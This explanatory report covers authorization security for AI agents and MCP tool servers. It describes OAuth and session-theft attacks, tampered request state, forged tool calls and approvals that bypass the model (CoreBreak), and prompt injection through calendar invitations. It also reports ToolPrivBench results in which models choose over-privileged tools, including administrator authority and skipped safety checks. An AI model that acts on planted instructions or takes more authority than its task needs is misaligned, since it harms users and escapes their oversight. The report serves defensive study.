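| Show the return address on the consent page | 72 | 60.5% |
| Match the return address to the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Reject client IDs that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Use PKCE with the outside service too | 12 | 10.1% |
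| Protect a return address stored in OAuth state | 7 | 5.9% |
| Accept each authorization code only once | 6 | 5.0% |
| Use an unpredictable state value | 3 | 2.5% |

The flaw in the first row accounts for much of the finding. Only servers with open registration could have that flaw, and all 119 were chosen for having open registration, so the selection favours it. Its rate can't be applied to the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise open registration. An attacker who registers a client still needs a user to approve it. The flaw is more dangerous when the consent page hides the return address, because the user then has little chance of noticing where the authorization will go. PKCE doesn't help here, because the attacker's client starts the login and holds the secret.

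Failures are also widespread among ordinary OAuth providers. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, an earlier test of 100 such providers, which found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of them. Weak PKCE seems to be a bigger problem in MCP, since OAuch could bypass PKCE at only 43% of the providers that supported it.

The detection software raised 379 alerts. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 325 by hand and left the 54 false alarms out of the reported total. Their counts by type add up to 335, and they don't explain the difference. The software missed one known flaw, which gives a detection rate of 99.69%, but nobody searched the servers exhaustively for others. The researchers obtained nine CVE numbers, seven of them for unrestricted registration.

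### An altered return address in OAuth state

One of the rarer flaws led to a complete account takeover. The affected tool server managed projects and databases, and sent users to an outside service to log in. It then had to return each user to the right client. In OAuth, a value called state is sent with the login request and returned with the reply so that the two can be matched. The server put the client's return address in this value, in a form that anyone could decode and edit.

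An attacker could start a login, change the return address in the state value, and persuade a victim to open the altered link. The victim then logged in at the real outside service. When the service replied, the tool server did not check that the state value was the one it had issued, so it used the altered return address and sent the victim's authorization to the attacker.

Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the return address on the server and putting only a random identifier in the state value. The server must also tie that identifier to the user's session, so that one person can't complete a login that another began. Of the 81 servers that relied on an outside service, 40 carried routing information in the state value and seven accepted an altered address.

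### Tying each permission to a caller

Huang and colleagues propose that a tool server create a separate session when a client connects, record the caller's identity and token in it, and check every tool call against that session. The household's calendar server would then keep the owner's token under the owner's identity. If the lodger called the server, it would find no token for them and prompt them to log in to their own calendar.

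Their sample code falls short of this because it compares a stored client ID with a name the client supplies when it connects, without verifying that name. The lodger's agent could pass by giving the name of the owner's client, much as an OpenClaw client once became an administrator by labelling itself as part of the backend. Later calls to any tool need only an existing session. Developers copy sample code, even sketches like this one. A working version should take the caller's identity from a token it has validated, then check whether that caller may use that tool. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed protocol sessions, so servers that follow it have to do this on each request anyway.

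Huang and colleagues did not measure the repair's overhead. It probably takes little computing time, given that Prakash verified a more elaborate token in under a millisecond. It adds more work for users and developers. If four people's agents share the calendar server, each person has to consent, and the server has to store four tokens and match each call to the right one. A job that runs at night with no user present needs its own approved identity. Some developers will find it hard to give up the convenience of a single saved login.

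The other defence that Huang and colleagues discuss is running the server in a sandbox, which avoids these drawbacks by limiting the files, programs and networks the server can use. A sandbox would contain a server that runs commands for strangers, but it would not keep the lodger out of the owner's calendar, because the server needs calendar access to work.

A company with dozens of tool servers may prefer not to repair each one. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* puts a single access point in front of them, partly so that the company can cut off someone who leaves in one place. Smithery's shared login works similarly. But a login only establishes who is calling. If the access point forwards the call without the caller's identity, the server behind it will still use its one stored token for everyone, and each caller can do whatever that token allows unless the access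 point itself restricts them.

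## Protocol sessions removed and forged tool calls found, July and August 2026

A tool server that receives the caller's identity still has to check it on every call. Until July 2026, MCP had a session identifier that linked a request to earlier ones, and developers could be tempted to rely on it instead of checking identity. The July revision removed it. In early August, two researchers described agent platforms that had a related weakness because they ran tools based on a conversation history or an approval that a caller could have forged.

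### How an MCP session worked

Under the November 2025 revision, a client began with a handshake in which it stated its protocol version, capabilities and name, and the server replied with its own. If the server issued a session ID, the client attached it to every later request. Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the handshake was mandatory but the session ID was optional for the server. Vaswani's older server kept one entry in memory for each session and looked it up by ID.

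The server used the session ID to keep track of what a client had been doing. Clients already sent their API key or OAuth token with each HTTP request, so the server did not need the ID to identify them. But a developer could check the token during the handshake and afterwards check only the session ID. That server would have the same flaw as the gateway that marks a connection as admin at eleven and never rechecks it, and somebody could also copy the ID to another machine.

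The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, written for the November revision, describes two attacks that use a stolen or guessed session ID. If the lodger finds the ID of the owner's calendar session in a log file and the server skips the token check, the lodger can send requests with that ID and edit the calendar as the owner.

The second attack targets the owner's agent. Large services run several copies of a server, which may share a queue of messages for clients. The attacker sends an event to one copy under the owner's session ID, and that copy puts it in the queue. Another copy collects the event and delivers it to the owner's agent, which may act on the text. Some servers also let a client resume an interrupted response. On these servers, an attacker could send a request with the stolen ID and disconnect early, so that the owner's client would receive the response instead.

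The November guidance required servers with authorization to verify every request and forbade them to use sessions for authentication. It also required unpredictable session IDs, which prevent guessing but not theft. To limit the harm from theft, it recommended storing session data under both the session ID and the user's ID, with the user's ID taken from the verified token. If an attacker then used a stolen session ID with their own token, the server would find no matching data. Servers without logins can't use this protection because they have no user ID to add.

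### One call before and after the July revision

Suppose the household's gateway asks the calendar server for Friday's events. Under the November rules, it would send an opening message, receive the server's reply and a session ID, and then send the call with the ID attached. The July rules replace these steps with one request containing everything the server needs.

| Part of the exchange | November 2025 | July 2026 |
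|---|---|---|
| Handshake | Required before the first call | None |
| Protocol version and client capabilities | Sent once, in the handshake | Sent with every request |
| Client's name | Sent once, in the handshake | Recommended with every request |
| Session ID | Sent with every later request, if the server issued one | None |
| Access token, where the server requires one | Sent with every request | Sent with every request |
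| After a broken response | Client could resume, if the server allowed it | Client sends a new request |

The access token is the only item in the table that can prove who is calling, and it works the same way in both revisions. The change adds little security for servers that already checked the token on every request, and it leaves servers that never checked it as open as before. The revision matters most to developers who used the session ID in place of the token, because they can no longer do that.

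Removing resumption closes one route for planting events, but the client can't tell whether an interrupted call finished. Model Context Protocol requires the client to send the call again under a new request ID. The server may have finished the work before the connection broke, and Vaswani warns that calls can still have side effects in a stateless protocol. Moving the dentist appointment to Friday twice does no harm, but repeating a request to create an appointment could leave two in the calendar.

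The July revision also requires clients to repeat the method and tool name in the request's headers, so that intermediary servers can read them without reading the body. The tool server must reject a request if its headers and body do not match. Without that check, a gateway that reads only the headers could let through a request whose headers name a tool for reading the calendar but whose body calls a deletion tool.

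### Why the maintainers removed sessions

The maintainers' reasons mostly concerned running large services. According to the release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), a remote server previously needed a shared session store and "sticky" routing, which sends each client back to the same copy of the server. Under the new rules, any copy can answer any request. Google likewise describes the session ID as tying a client to the container that held its session in memory.

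Safety was a smaller part of the argument. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of the working group's discussions, the old rules left the meaning of a session unclear. If a developer made the wrong assumption, two conversations could share state on one server, and instructions from one could influence the other. A team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, first ran its server without sessions. This worked well, and the team later added session IDs only to track which clients made which calls.

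Sessions had also served as a boundary in one earlier experimental feature, which let a client list its long-running tasks. The maintainers removed the listing because they could not limit it safely without sessions.

Old sessions will not disappear at once. Vaswani doesn't consider the change breaking, because the new software libraries can also answer older clients, but the maintainers say the release contains breaking changes. Both descriptions are fair, since the libraries serve older clients without giving them real sessions. A developer whose older clients depend on sessions has to keep the old server code running beside the new, and the old code still needs the November protections.

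### State handles and the caller's name

In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) proposed replacing hidden session state with handles that the model itself passes from one call to the next. For example, the calendar server might give the owner's agent a handle for a draft of next week's schedule, and the agent would include the handle in each request to change the draft. The maintainers found that this is often more useful than sessions, because a model can combine handles and pass them between tools.

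A stolen handle causes the same problem as a stolen session ID if the server treats it as proof of identity. Current Model Context Protocol guidance keeps the earlier fix. The server should store the draft under both the owner's verified user ID and the handle, and reject the handle when anyone else presents it. The model can now read handles, so a stranger could send an invitation telling it to repeat one. This fix would stop the stranger from using that handle, but it doesn't stop a misled agent from changing the wrong one of the owner's own drafts.

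The name that a client sends with each request does not prove the client's identity either, because any program can send the name of the owner's agent. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes this field as descriptive information, not an authenticated identity. A server can use the name for statistics or to work around a known bug, but not to decide permissions.

### Request state that the client could edit

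Sometimes a server has to ask a question in the middle of a call. Before July 2026, it could keep the call open and send the question to the client. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this with two separate requests, which for a deletion might work as follows:

1. The gateway asks the calendar server to delete three events.
2. The server replies that it needs confirmation. It includes a question for the owner and a string called request state, which records the pending deletion.
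3. The gateway shows the owner the question.
4. The gateway sends the original call again, with the owner's answer and an unchanged copy of the string.
5. The server, or another copy of it, reads the string and finishes the job.

The server doesn't need to store anything between steps 2 and 5 because the client carries the record, but this also lets a dishonest client edit it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example in which the string contains a step number and the names of the files to delete. A client changes the step number to a step after the confirmation and substitutes a different file. If the server accepts the string, it deletes a file that nobody agreed to delete. The account takeover that Zhou and colleagues found in May similarly relied on an editable return address in OAuth state.

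Under the July rules, servers must treat request state as attacker-controlled. If the state affects authorization, resource access or the logic of the operation, the server must protect it against tampering and reject any state that fails the check. A server can do this by computing a code from the state with a secret key, then recomputing the code when the state comes back. It may omit this protection only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request.

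Developers can easily leave request state unprotected by accident because the encoded string looks unreadable. In the release-candidate announcement, the example for the question "Delete 3 files?" stores its request state in ordinary base64, which anyone can decode to a step number and three file names. The example in the final specification describes the string as protected. The official Python library reduces the risk further by sealing every outgoing string and verifying each one that returns, according to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*.

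A genuine string can still reach the server from the wrong person or at the wrong time. The specification therefore recommends also sealing the verified user, a short expiry time, and a description of the original request inside the string. If the lodger presented the owner's string, the server would see that it was issued to someone else. If the owner's client attached it to a request to delete different events, the server would see that the request did not match the sealed description.

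None of this stops the same user from sending the same request twice within the time limit. If an operation must happen only once, such as redeeming a voucher, the server has to record that it has used the string, so the service can't be wholly stateless.

The seal also doesn't verify the answer to the question. The server receives "yes" from the client and, as Liu notes, a valid code doesn't prove that a person reviewed the action. A dishonest client could answer without showing the owner anything. The server therefore needs to check that the caller has permission to delete events, whatever the answer.

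### CoreBreak: tool calls without a model

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of a company called Stealth, found several products that ran a tool when they received data formatted as a tool call, without verifying that the model had produced it. They presented the findings as CoreBreak at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The attacker does not have to mislead the model. On several of these paths the model never runs, so system prompts and training to refuse harmful requests have no effect. The damage still depends on which tools the agent has, and an attacker gains nothing from an agent with no sensitive tools.

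| Product | What an attacker needed | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore harness | A valid login to the service | 8.6 | On AWS's servers by July 31 |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, approvals | A way to add or alter events in an agent's session history | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, July 16 |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, resumable mode | A way to send tool calls inside a user's message, with an optional mode switched on | No separate score | Version 2.5.0, July 16 |
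| Vercel's harnesses for Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already running in a Linux sandbox during a session with host tools | 6.3 each | Versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28, July 10 |

The AWS flaw was the simplest. It affected the AgentCore harness, a managed service that runs the agent loop for customers. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that a caller could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the loop could run it directly. If the household's agent ran there, a guest with permission to chat with it could have named the door lock's tool and chosen the arguments. AWS now rejects requests whose last message contains a tool call from the caller, and customers did not have to do anything.

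Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer require a person's approval for each call to a tool. CVE-2026-18236 allowed an attacker who could write to the session history to forge that approval. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the code did not verify that the agent had the tool, that the tool required approval, or that the approved arguments matched the call recorded in the history. Google added all three checks. An attacker who can rewrite the whole history could presumably forge a matching call as well, so the stored history needs its own protection.

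Google's other fix makes ADK reject tool calls inside messages written by users. ADK had accepted these calls in a mode for resuming interrupted work. The researchers said Google issued a CVE number only for the forged approvals, because those affected the default configuration.

Vercel's harness packages connect coding agents to an application. They run the agent's code in a sandbox and keep more powerful tools, such as those for looking up secrets or deploying software, on the host machine. A relay passes tool calls from the sandbox to the host. It used to accept calls from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. To exploit this flaw, an attacker needed code already running in the sandbox, such as a malicious software dependency, which could include that path in its own command line. The new relay accepts a call only if it matches a tool name and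 input that just appeared in a message from the model. Each authorization works once and expires quickly.

The public records for the Vercel flaws contain errors that could mislead anyone checking versions. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes the Codex flaw but gives the package the OpenCode name. Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) reproduces the OpenCode record, which gives 1.0.28 as the fixed version in its text but also includes it in the list of affected versions.

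Vercel had fixed a similar fault in June, when it strengthened its software against approvals forged by a client. The company credited Claude and Anthropic's security team with finding it. Developers can now have the server sign each approval and recheck the tool's inputs before work resumes, but they have to turn signing on.

The advisories do not address whether anyone used these flaws against a live system. Ingber and Ivgi gave the vendors working demonstrations but did not publish them.

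### The resume path left in Strands

The researchers say AWS built the AgentCore harness on Strands, its open-source framework for writing agents. The Python version of Strands still contained the shortcut on August 5. If the latest message in the history contains a tool call, the loop skips the model and runs the tool. This lets an agent that stopped after the model chose a tool, but before the tool ran, continue without calling the model again.

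A contributor warned in April that outsiders might insert such a message and proposed removing the shortcut. The project closed the proposal on June 19 without adopting it. The researchers report that AWS considered the matter the customer's responsibility and responded with documentation. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* tells developers to build the history from their own application, or from storage that only the application can write to. Those who must accept history from callers should keep removing tool calls from the end until the last message contains none, since removing one message can leave another tool call at the end.

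AWS reasonably points out that many Strands applications are not exposed. An attacker can't insert a tool call into a program that accepts only typed text from its users and writes the history itself. But if the researchers are right about how AWS built the harness, AWS's own service passed callers' messages to this loop without removing the tool calls, and other developers are likely to make the same mistake. Just above the shortcut, the code has a safer, narrower branch that resumes only a tool call the agent itself stored before an interruption. Restricting resumption to that branch would keep most of the convenience, though it might break applications that supply tool calls on purpose.

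Strands Agents warns that even with the documented precaution, a forged tool result elsewhere in the history still reaches the model and can mislead it. For example, a caller could add a false result in which the calendar server confirms the owner's permission.

Proving that a model produced a tool call does not prove that the call is allowed. When a stranger's calendar invitation leads the model to delete the week's appointments, the call is genuine and would pass Vercel's new check. A policy engine placed directly in front of the tool applies the same rules to genuine and forged calls.

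### Testing eight rules for agent runtimes

Liu's benchmark, first released in June 2026 and revised in November, tests what happens when the checks sit in front of the tool. Liu sets out eight rules, or invariants, that should hold even if the model follows an attacker's instructions:

1. A tool's description or other text cannot grant authority.
2. An approval counts only if the caller also has a matching grant.
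3. Trusted code determines which resource a call affects, whatever the caller states.
4. Each grant, handle and approval belongs to a particular caller.
5. A grant covers stated actions and resources and ends when it expires or an administrator revokes it.
6. When a caller moves data by handle, the system checks both the source and the destination.
7. Every refusal leaves a record of that attempt.
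8. The server checks the protocol details of each request, and an approval works once.

A script attempts 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. It always tries the harmful action, so the results measure the checks and not a model's willingness to attack. Liu compared HCP, Liu's own runtime, with a separately written gateway that enforces the same eight rules and with three weaker configurations.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 25 |
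|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 18 | 25 |
| Connection checks, user approves every prompt | 11 | 24 |
| Connection checks, user declines high-risk prompts | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway with the eight rules | 0 | 25 |

The middle rows show that approval prompts achieve little unless a grant backs them. A user who always agreed let 11 attacks through. A user who refused high-risk actions blocked 11 legitimate tasks, and three attacks still succeeded because they never triggered a prompt that could stop them. The result of a fourth attack was unclear.

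Liu then removed HCP's checks one at a time in 16 separate copies of the code. Six more attacks succeeded without grant matching, and two more succeeded without the check on who owned a handle. Removing the protection on request state didn't change the results in the main set, but a separate test designed for that check then failed. The main-set result doesn't show that the protection is unnecessary, because no attack in that set depended on it alone.

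The perfect scores should be treated with some caution because Liu wrote the rules, the attacks and both successful systems. They show that the two designs enforce the rules in the cases Liu foresaw. The agreement between the designs still suggests that a company can add these checks to an existing gateway without adopting a new runtime.

Tests with live models provided less evidence about attacks. On 24 AgentDojo tasks, planted instructions reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but it never attempted the attacker's goal. Without checks, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed four attackers' goals, including a money transfer. With the checks, it made ten calls towards such goals, seven under the gateway and three under HCP, and all ten failed. A follow-up with three more models produced no attempts, even without checks.

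The same follow-up shows more clearly how much the checks reduce task completion. With no attack under way, the models completed 68 of 69 scored sessions without checks, 60 of 68 under the gateway and 59 of 67 under HCP. Liu had derived the grants from the benchmark's solutions, which list exactly the changes each task requires. A household has no such list, so real grants would probably be looser, stricter in the wrong places, or both.

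Both designs check each call but do not control what it contains, so on real MCP servers an agent could read a secret and then send it to a permitted address as ordinary text. A limit on the whole session stopped this, but it also blocked an unrelated note after the agent had read the secret. Liu had better results when the agent received a handle in place of the secret's text, which let the system block a transfer of the secret and allow the note. This fails if the agent already knows the secret from somewhere else, or if nobody has labelled the source as sensitive.

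HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file, so speed is no reason to omit the checks. But it keeps its records of used approvals only in the memory of one process, so after a crash or with several copies of the server running, it cannot guarantee that an approval works only once.

### Resuming a task without restoring its permissions

Suppose the owner's sister has her own login at the calendar server. At 11:00, her agent asks to delete three events, and the server returns a question with sealed request state. At 11:05, the owner withdraws the sister's right to edit. At 11:10, the sister answers yes, and her agent sends the state back.

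The state passes every check described so far. It is unaltered and unexpired, and it comes from the right user with the right request. It correctly records that a deletion of three events was waiting for an answer. But the server sealed it before the owner changed the sister's rights, so it doesn't show whether she may delete events now. HCP checks the current grants again after it accepts an approval, and the deletion fails.

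The same rule applies to the other failures. A server can use restored state to learn what was happening, but it must decide again what to allow. A session ID or handle only identifies earlier work, and a message history only records which tool a model chose. OpenClaw's pairing record is different because the owner's changes update it. The gateway's reconnect flaws arose when it relied on the client's claims instead of that record.

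Checking permission again for each call can interrupt a job halfway. If an agent moves a dentist appointment by deleting it on Thursday and creating it on Friday, and its permission ends between the two calls, the appointment is lost from the calendar. Keeping the old permission until the job is done would prevent this, but it would also give someone using stolen access time to finish. The calendar server can avoid this tradeoff by offering the move as a single operation and checking permission once, immediately before it makes the change.

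## Permissions narrowed to the task, 2026

A check made immediately before a change can still allow too much. If the owner types "move my Tuesday meeting", the scope that permits this would also let the agent move every meeting in December. The owner granted that scope correctly, but it is much broader than the request.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, explain this gap by distinguishing a tool from its arguments. An OAuth scope can cover a tool, such as a bank transfer, but not the amount or recipient in a particular request. A user who wants to pay Bob $100 must therefore let the agent make transfers in general or give up on the task. Finer scopes help only a little, because designers would need one for every combination of amount and recipient. Some values also aren't known when the user consents, such as a quarter of a balance that the agent has to look up.

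Excess authority is also common in skills, the add-on packages that teach an agent how to do a kind of task. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them, almost 10%, could do more than the user's task required.

### From a calendar scope to one change

A platform can narrow a permission at several levels. For the Tuesday meeting, they look like this:

| Level | What the broad scope allows | What the request needs |
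|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Reading, creating, moving, deleting and sharing events | Finding events and moving one |
| Single call | Any number of moves | One move |
| Arguments | Any event and any new time | The Tuesday meeting and the time the owner chose |
| Data returned | Every event, with guests and notes | The titles and times of Tuesday's events |
| Subagent | Everything the main agent may do | Moving that one event |

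Hiding the tools for deleting and sharing is the easiest step, but the move tool can still change any meeting. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks by default treat showing a tool to the model as authorizing its use.

The request doesn't give the platform enough detail to restrict the arguments. The owner hasn't given a new time and may have two meetings on Tuesday. If the owner adds "to Wednesday at ten" and has only one meeting on Tuesday, the platform can permit just that event ID and that new time.

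A tool call's arguments can also disclose too much information. If the agent moves the right meeting but adds a note telling the guests that the owner has a hospital appointment, it reveals something the calendar service did not need. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that intercepts tool calls and removes unnecessary personal data.

Limiting the returned data protects the owner's privacy and reduces the text that could mislead the model. For example, an agent can find Tuesday's meeting without reading the invitation's description, where a stranger can write a long instruction. A title can also contain an instruction, so withholding descriptions makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

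If the main agent hands the job to a subagent, a delegation token can carry the narrower limits, but someone or something still has to choose them. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), before a coding agent reads any files or tool results, its model predicts what permissions the whole task will need, and ordinary code turns that prediction into a ceiling on permissions. When the agent later delegates part of the work, the permissions it proposes for the subagent must fit under that ceiling. An instruction hidden in a file can't raise the ceiling because the agent reads the file after the ceiling is set.

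The permission should also end once the meeting has moved. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call correctly and maintaining least privilege throughout a task. Even if every call is correctly authorized, an agent can violate least privilege by keeping access to a tool it has finished using, as happens when scopes accumulate through step-up authorization.

### Filtering the tools at each step

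*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Fujitsu Research, limits which tools an agent can see and then checks individual calls. It begins before deployment by working out which tools the agent actually has.

AgenTRIM scans the agent's code and lists the tools it appears to contain. For each tool, a language model writes a prompt meant to trigger it, and the agent runs the prompt in a controlled environment. The record of the run shows whether the tool exists and what it returned. The model then replaces the developer's description of the tool with one based on this behaviour. AgenTRIM also searches for tools that the code did not reveal. It then labels tools that make lasting changes as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk.

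While the agent works, it proposes one or more calls at each step, and a fixed rule sets the tools available for that step:

- If every proposed tool is low-risk, the agent keeps access to all low-risk tools.
- If every proposed tool is high-risk, it gets only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, it gets only low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait.

A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives only the call and a short summary of progress, not the agent's reasoning. A model writes the summary from the user's request, the calls so far and their results.

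For the Tuesday meeting, the agent can search the calendar with any reading tool. When it proposes the move, the rule allows only the move tool, and the judge compares the call with the summary. But if a stranger's invitation leads the agent to propose only a deletion, the rule allows the deletion tool. Only the judge can then stop the call, and the judge is a language model whose summary draws on tool results that an attacker may have written.

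With GPT-4o as the agent, AgenTRIM nevertheless cut attack success on AgentDojo from 24.3% to 2.3%. Task completion rose from 71.1% to 77.1% without attacks and from 60.4% to 69.2% under attack. The progress summary probably explains much of the gain in completion, because the undefended agent often called the same tool repeatedly, and completion dropped when the researchers removed the summary. Repeating the user's request to the agent gave slightly higher completion than AgenTRIM but let 11.9% of attacks succeed.

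Betser and colleagues also report a better balance of safety and usefulness than Progent or CaMeL achieved. That comparison is weaker because they took the figures for those two systems from papers that used different models and had different starting rates.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded came from one planted instruction to visit a website. The researchers put it in all 21 Slack tasks, and it worked about half the time. Visiting a page requires only a reading tool, so the call never reached the judge. A company can relabel such tools as high-risk, but when the researchers labelled every tool that way, the agent completed far fewer tasks. Labelling every tool low-risk sharply increased successful attacks.

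Across 500 test agents with tools drawn from a pool of 20, the preparation stage found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. Replacing the descriptions also stopped every attack in which one tool's description contained an instruction to call another. During use, an agent with AgenTRIM took about 1.8 times as long as the undefended agent and cost twice as much.

### Deriving permissions from the wording of the task

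PAuth, a design by Sharma and colleagues, sets permissions at the level of call arguments and doesn't require trusting the agent. Each server processes the user's task itself to determine which calls it should receive. In their main example, the user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both banks.
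2. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. The program never runs. Ordinary code extracts the part that determines each call the bank should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call an NL slice, for "natural language".
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi answers $1,200 in a signed envelope that records both the value and the request that produced it.
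4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides 1,200 by 4. The result matches, so Chase makes the payment.
5. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that exact payment.

The banks' models receive only the task and the list of tools, so text planted on a website or in an email cannot reach them. If a model fails to produce a valid program after two retries, the bank prompts the user before allowing any call.

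For the Tuesday meeting, supposing that Tuesday is December 8, the calendar server might derive a rule like this one, written in PAuth's style:

```
let events = Calendar.list_events("2026-12-08")
assert len(events) == 1
Calendar.move_event(first(events).id, "2026-12-09T10:00")
```

The rules now allow only one change instead of everything in the broad scope. A deletion matches no rule, and neither does moving the meeting to Thursday. If a stranger's invitation adds a second event to Tuesday, the condition on the second line fails and the server asks the owner which event to move.

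If the server's model had omitted that second line, the rule would have covered whichever event came first, possibly the stranger's. One of Sharma and colleagues' own examples is similarly loose. The user asks to refund 10.00 that a friend has just sent, and the rule sends it to whoever made the first matching payment of 10.00 in the recent transactions. The bank's signature proves who sent that payment, but the rule doesn't check that the sender is the friend.

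The researchers tested PAuth on AuthBench, a benchmark they built with 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from those tasks by changing an argument, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth authorized all 100 tasks without asking the user and stopped all 634 deviating calls. The results were the same on AgentDojo's software and on OpenClaw. When PAuth stops a call, the server would ask the user about it, so the protection depends on the user's answers.

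The 100 tasks had also been carefully reworded. With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth authorized 71 without asking a question. The other 29 omitted a detail or told the agent to find it elsewhere. For example, one original task asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack using details in a message, while the reworded version gives the colleague's email address and the channels.

Somebody has to read the message before the task can be that precise. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent read it, fill in the missing value and highlight that value for the user to confirm. This would bring back the problem of the homeowner whose daughter's ID was in a message that an attacker had altered, because the homeowner would have to know whether the ID on the screen was the daughter's.

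Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the kind of task, and every server involved has to pay for its own translation. Every server also receives the full wording of the task. PAuth doesn't prevent an agent from replaying an authorized call from another session. Sharma and colleagues consider preventing this the server's responsibility.

### Finding the smallest scope

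In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) keep ordinary scopes and look for the smallest set the task needs. They object to hand-written policies because writing them requires security expertise, and to letting a language model decide what to restrict because that offers no rigorous guarantee.

MiniScope starts from the way OAuth scopes contain one another. A scope for editing events may include reading them, for example, and a scope for managing a calendar may include both. This gives a partial order, in which some scopes are clearly broader than others. Where several choices remain, MiniScope assigns costs to them and solves an integer program, a calculation that finds the cheapest combination of yes-or-no decisions. In its simplest form, such a program would be:

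- minimize the total cost of the chosen scopes
- subject to at least one chosen scope covering each tool the task needs

Suppose permission to read events has a weight of 1, permission to edit them has a weight of 3 and includes reading, and permission to manage the calendar has a weight of 8 and includes everything. The Tuesday request needs one tool to find events and another to move them. The editing scope covers both with a weight of 3, so the program selects it and leaves out the right to share the calendar. But the agent could still move any meeting, because an ordinary scope can't specify the event's ID or the new time.

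A task may also have no single smallest scope, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out. For example, one scope might allow editing events on every calendar the owner uses, while another allows full control of the work calendar alone. Either would let the agent move the meeting, and neither contains the other. An integer program will still choose one, but its choice depends on the assigned costs. An administrator who fears changes to family appointments and one who fears unwanted sharing could reasonably set those costs differently. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique.

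### Do agents choose the less powerful tool?

Even when a platform narrows permissions tightly, an agent often has several permitted ways to do a task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models choose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would be enough.

The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including healthcare, databases and infrastructure. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needs, and any one of the six can complete it. For instance, to change an employee's manager, the agent could use the personnel system's normal form or write directly to the employee database. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool was sufficient.

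The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as server maintenance, but a second call would have worked. The powerful tools worked on the first call. Yang and colleagues counted a task as over-privileged if, within five turns, the model used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try. The overall rates below combine the study's results for five types of risk.

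| Model | Over-privileged tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% |

Tool failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after one ordinary tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35. The rates therefore describe agents whose ordinary tools always fail at first, and probably overstate how often the same models would overreach when their tools work. Stronger models have also appeared since.

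Models most often took administrator authority or bypassed a safety check. They were less likely to choose a tool that affected more people or systems than the task required.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their use of over-privileged tools. After one such training run, Ministral 8B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. A Qwen model's harmful-behaviour score also improved greatly, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to correct an employee's record is harmless, so learning to refuse harmful requests does not teach a model to avoid using an over-privileged tool for it.

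Yang and colleagues then told models to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. This reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened as the ordinary tools failed.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first trained three small Qwen models on 1,994 examples of comparing tools and recovering from errors. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. A model earned 1 point for finishing a task with ordinary tools alone, and 0.3 for using a powerful tool only after trying all the ordinary ones. It lost 1 point if it used a powerful tool before trying them all.

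Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Of the other two models, the one that reasons before answering finished at 18.9% and the other at 39.7%. All three kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use. The training tasks were new but followed the same design as the test, so the models may have learned the benchmark's pattern of brief errors better than they learned least privilege in general.

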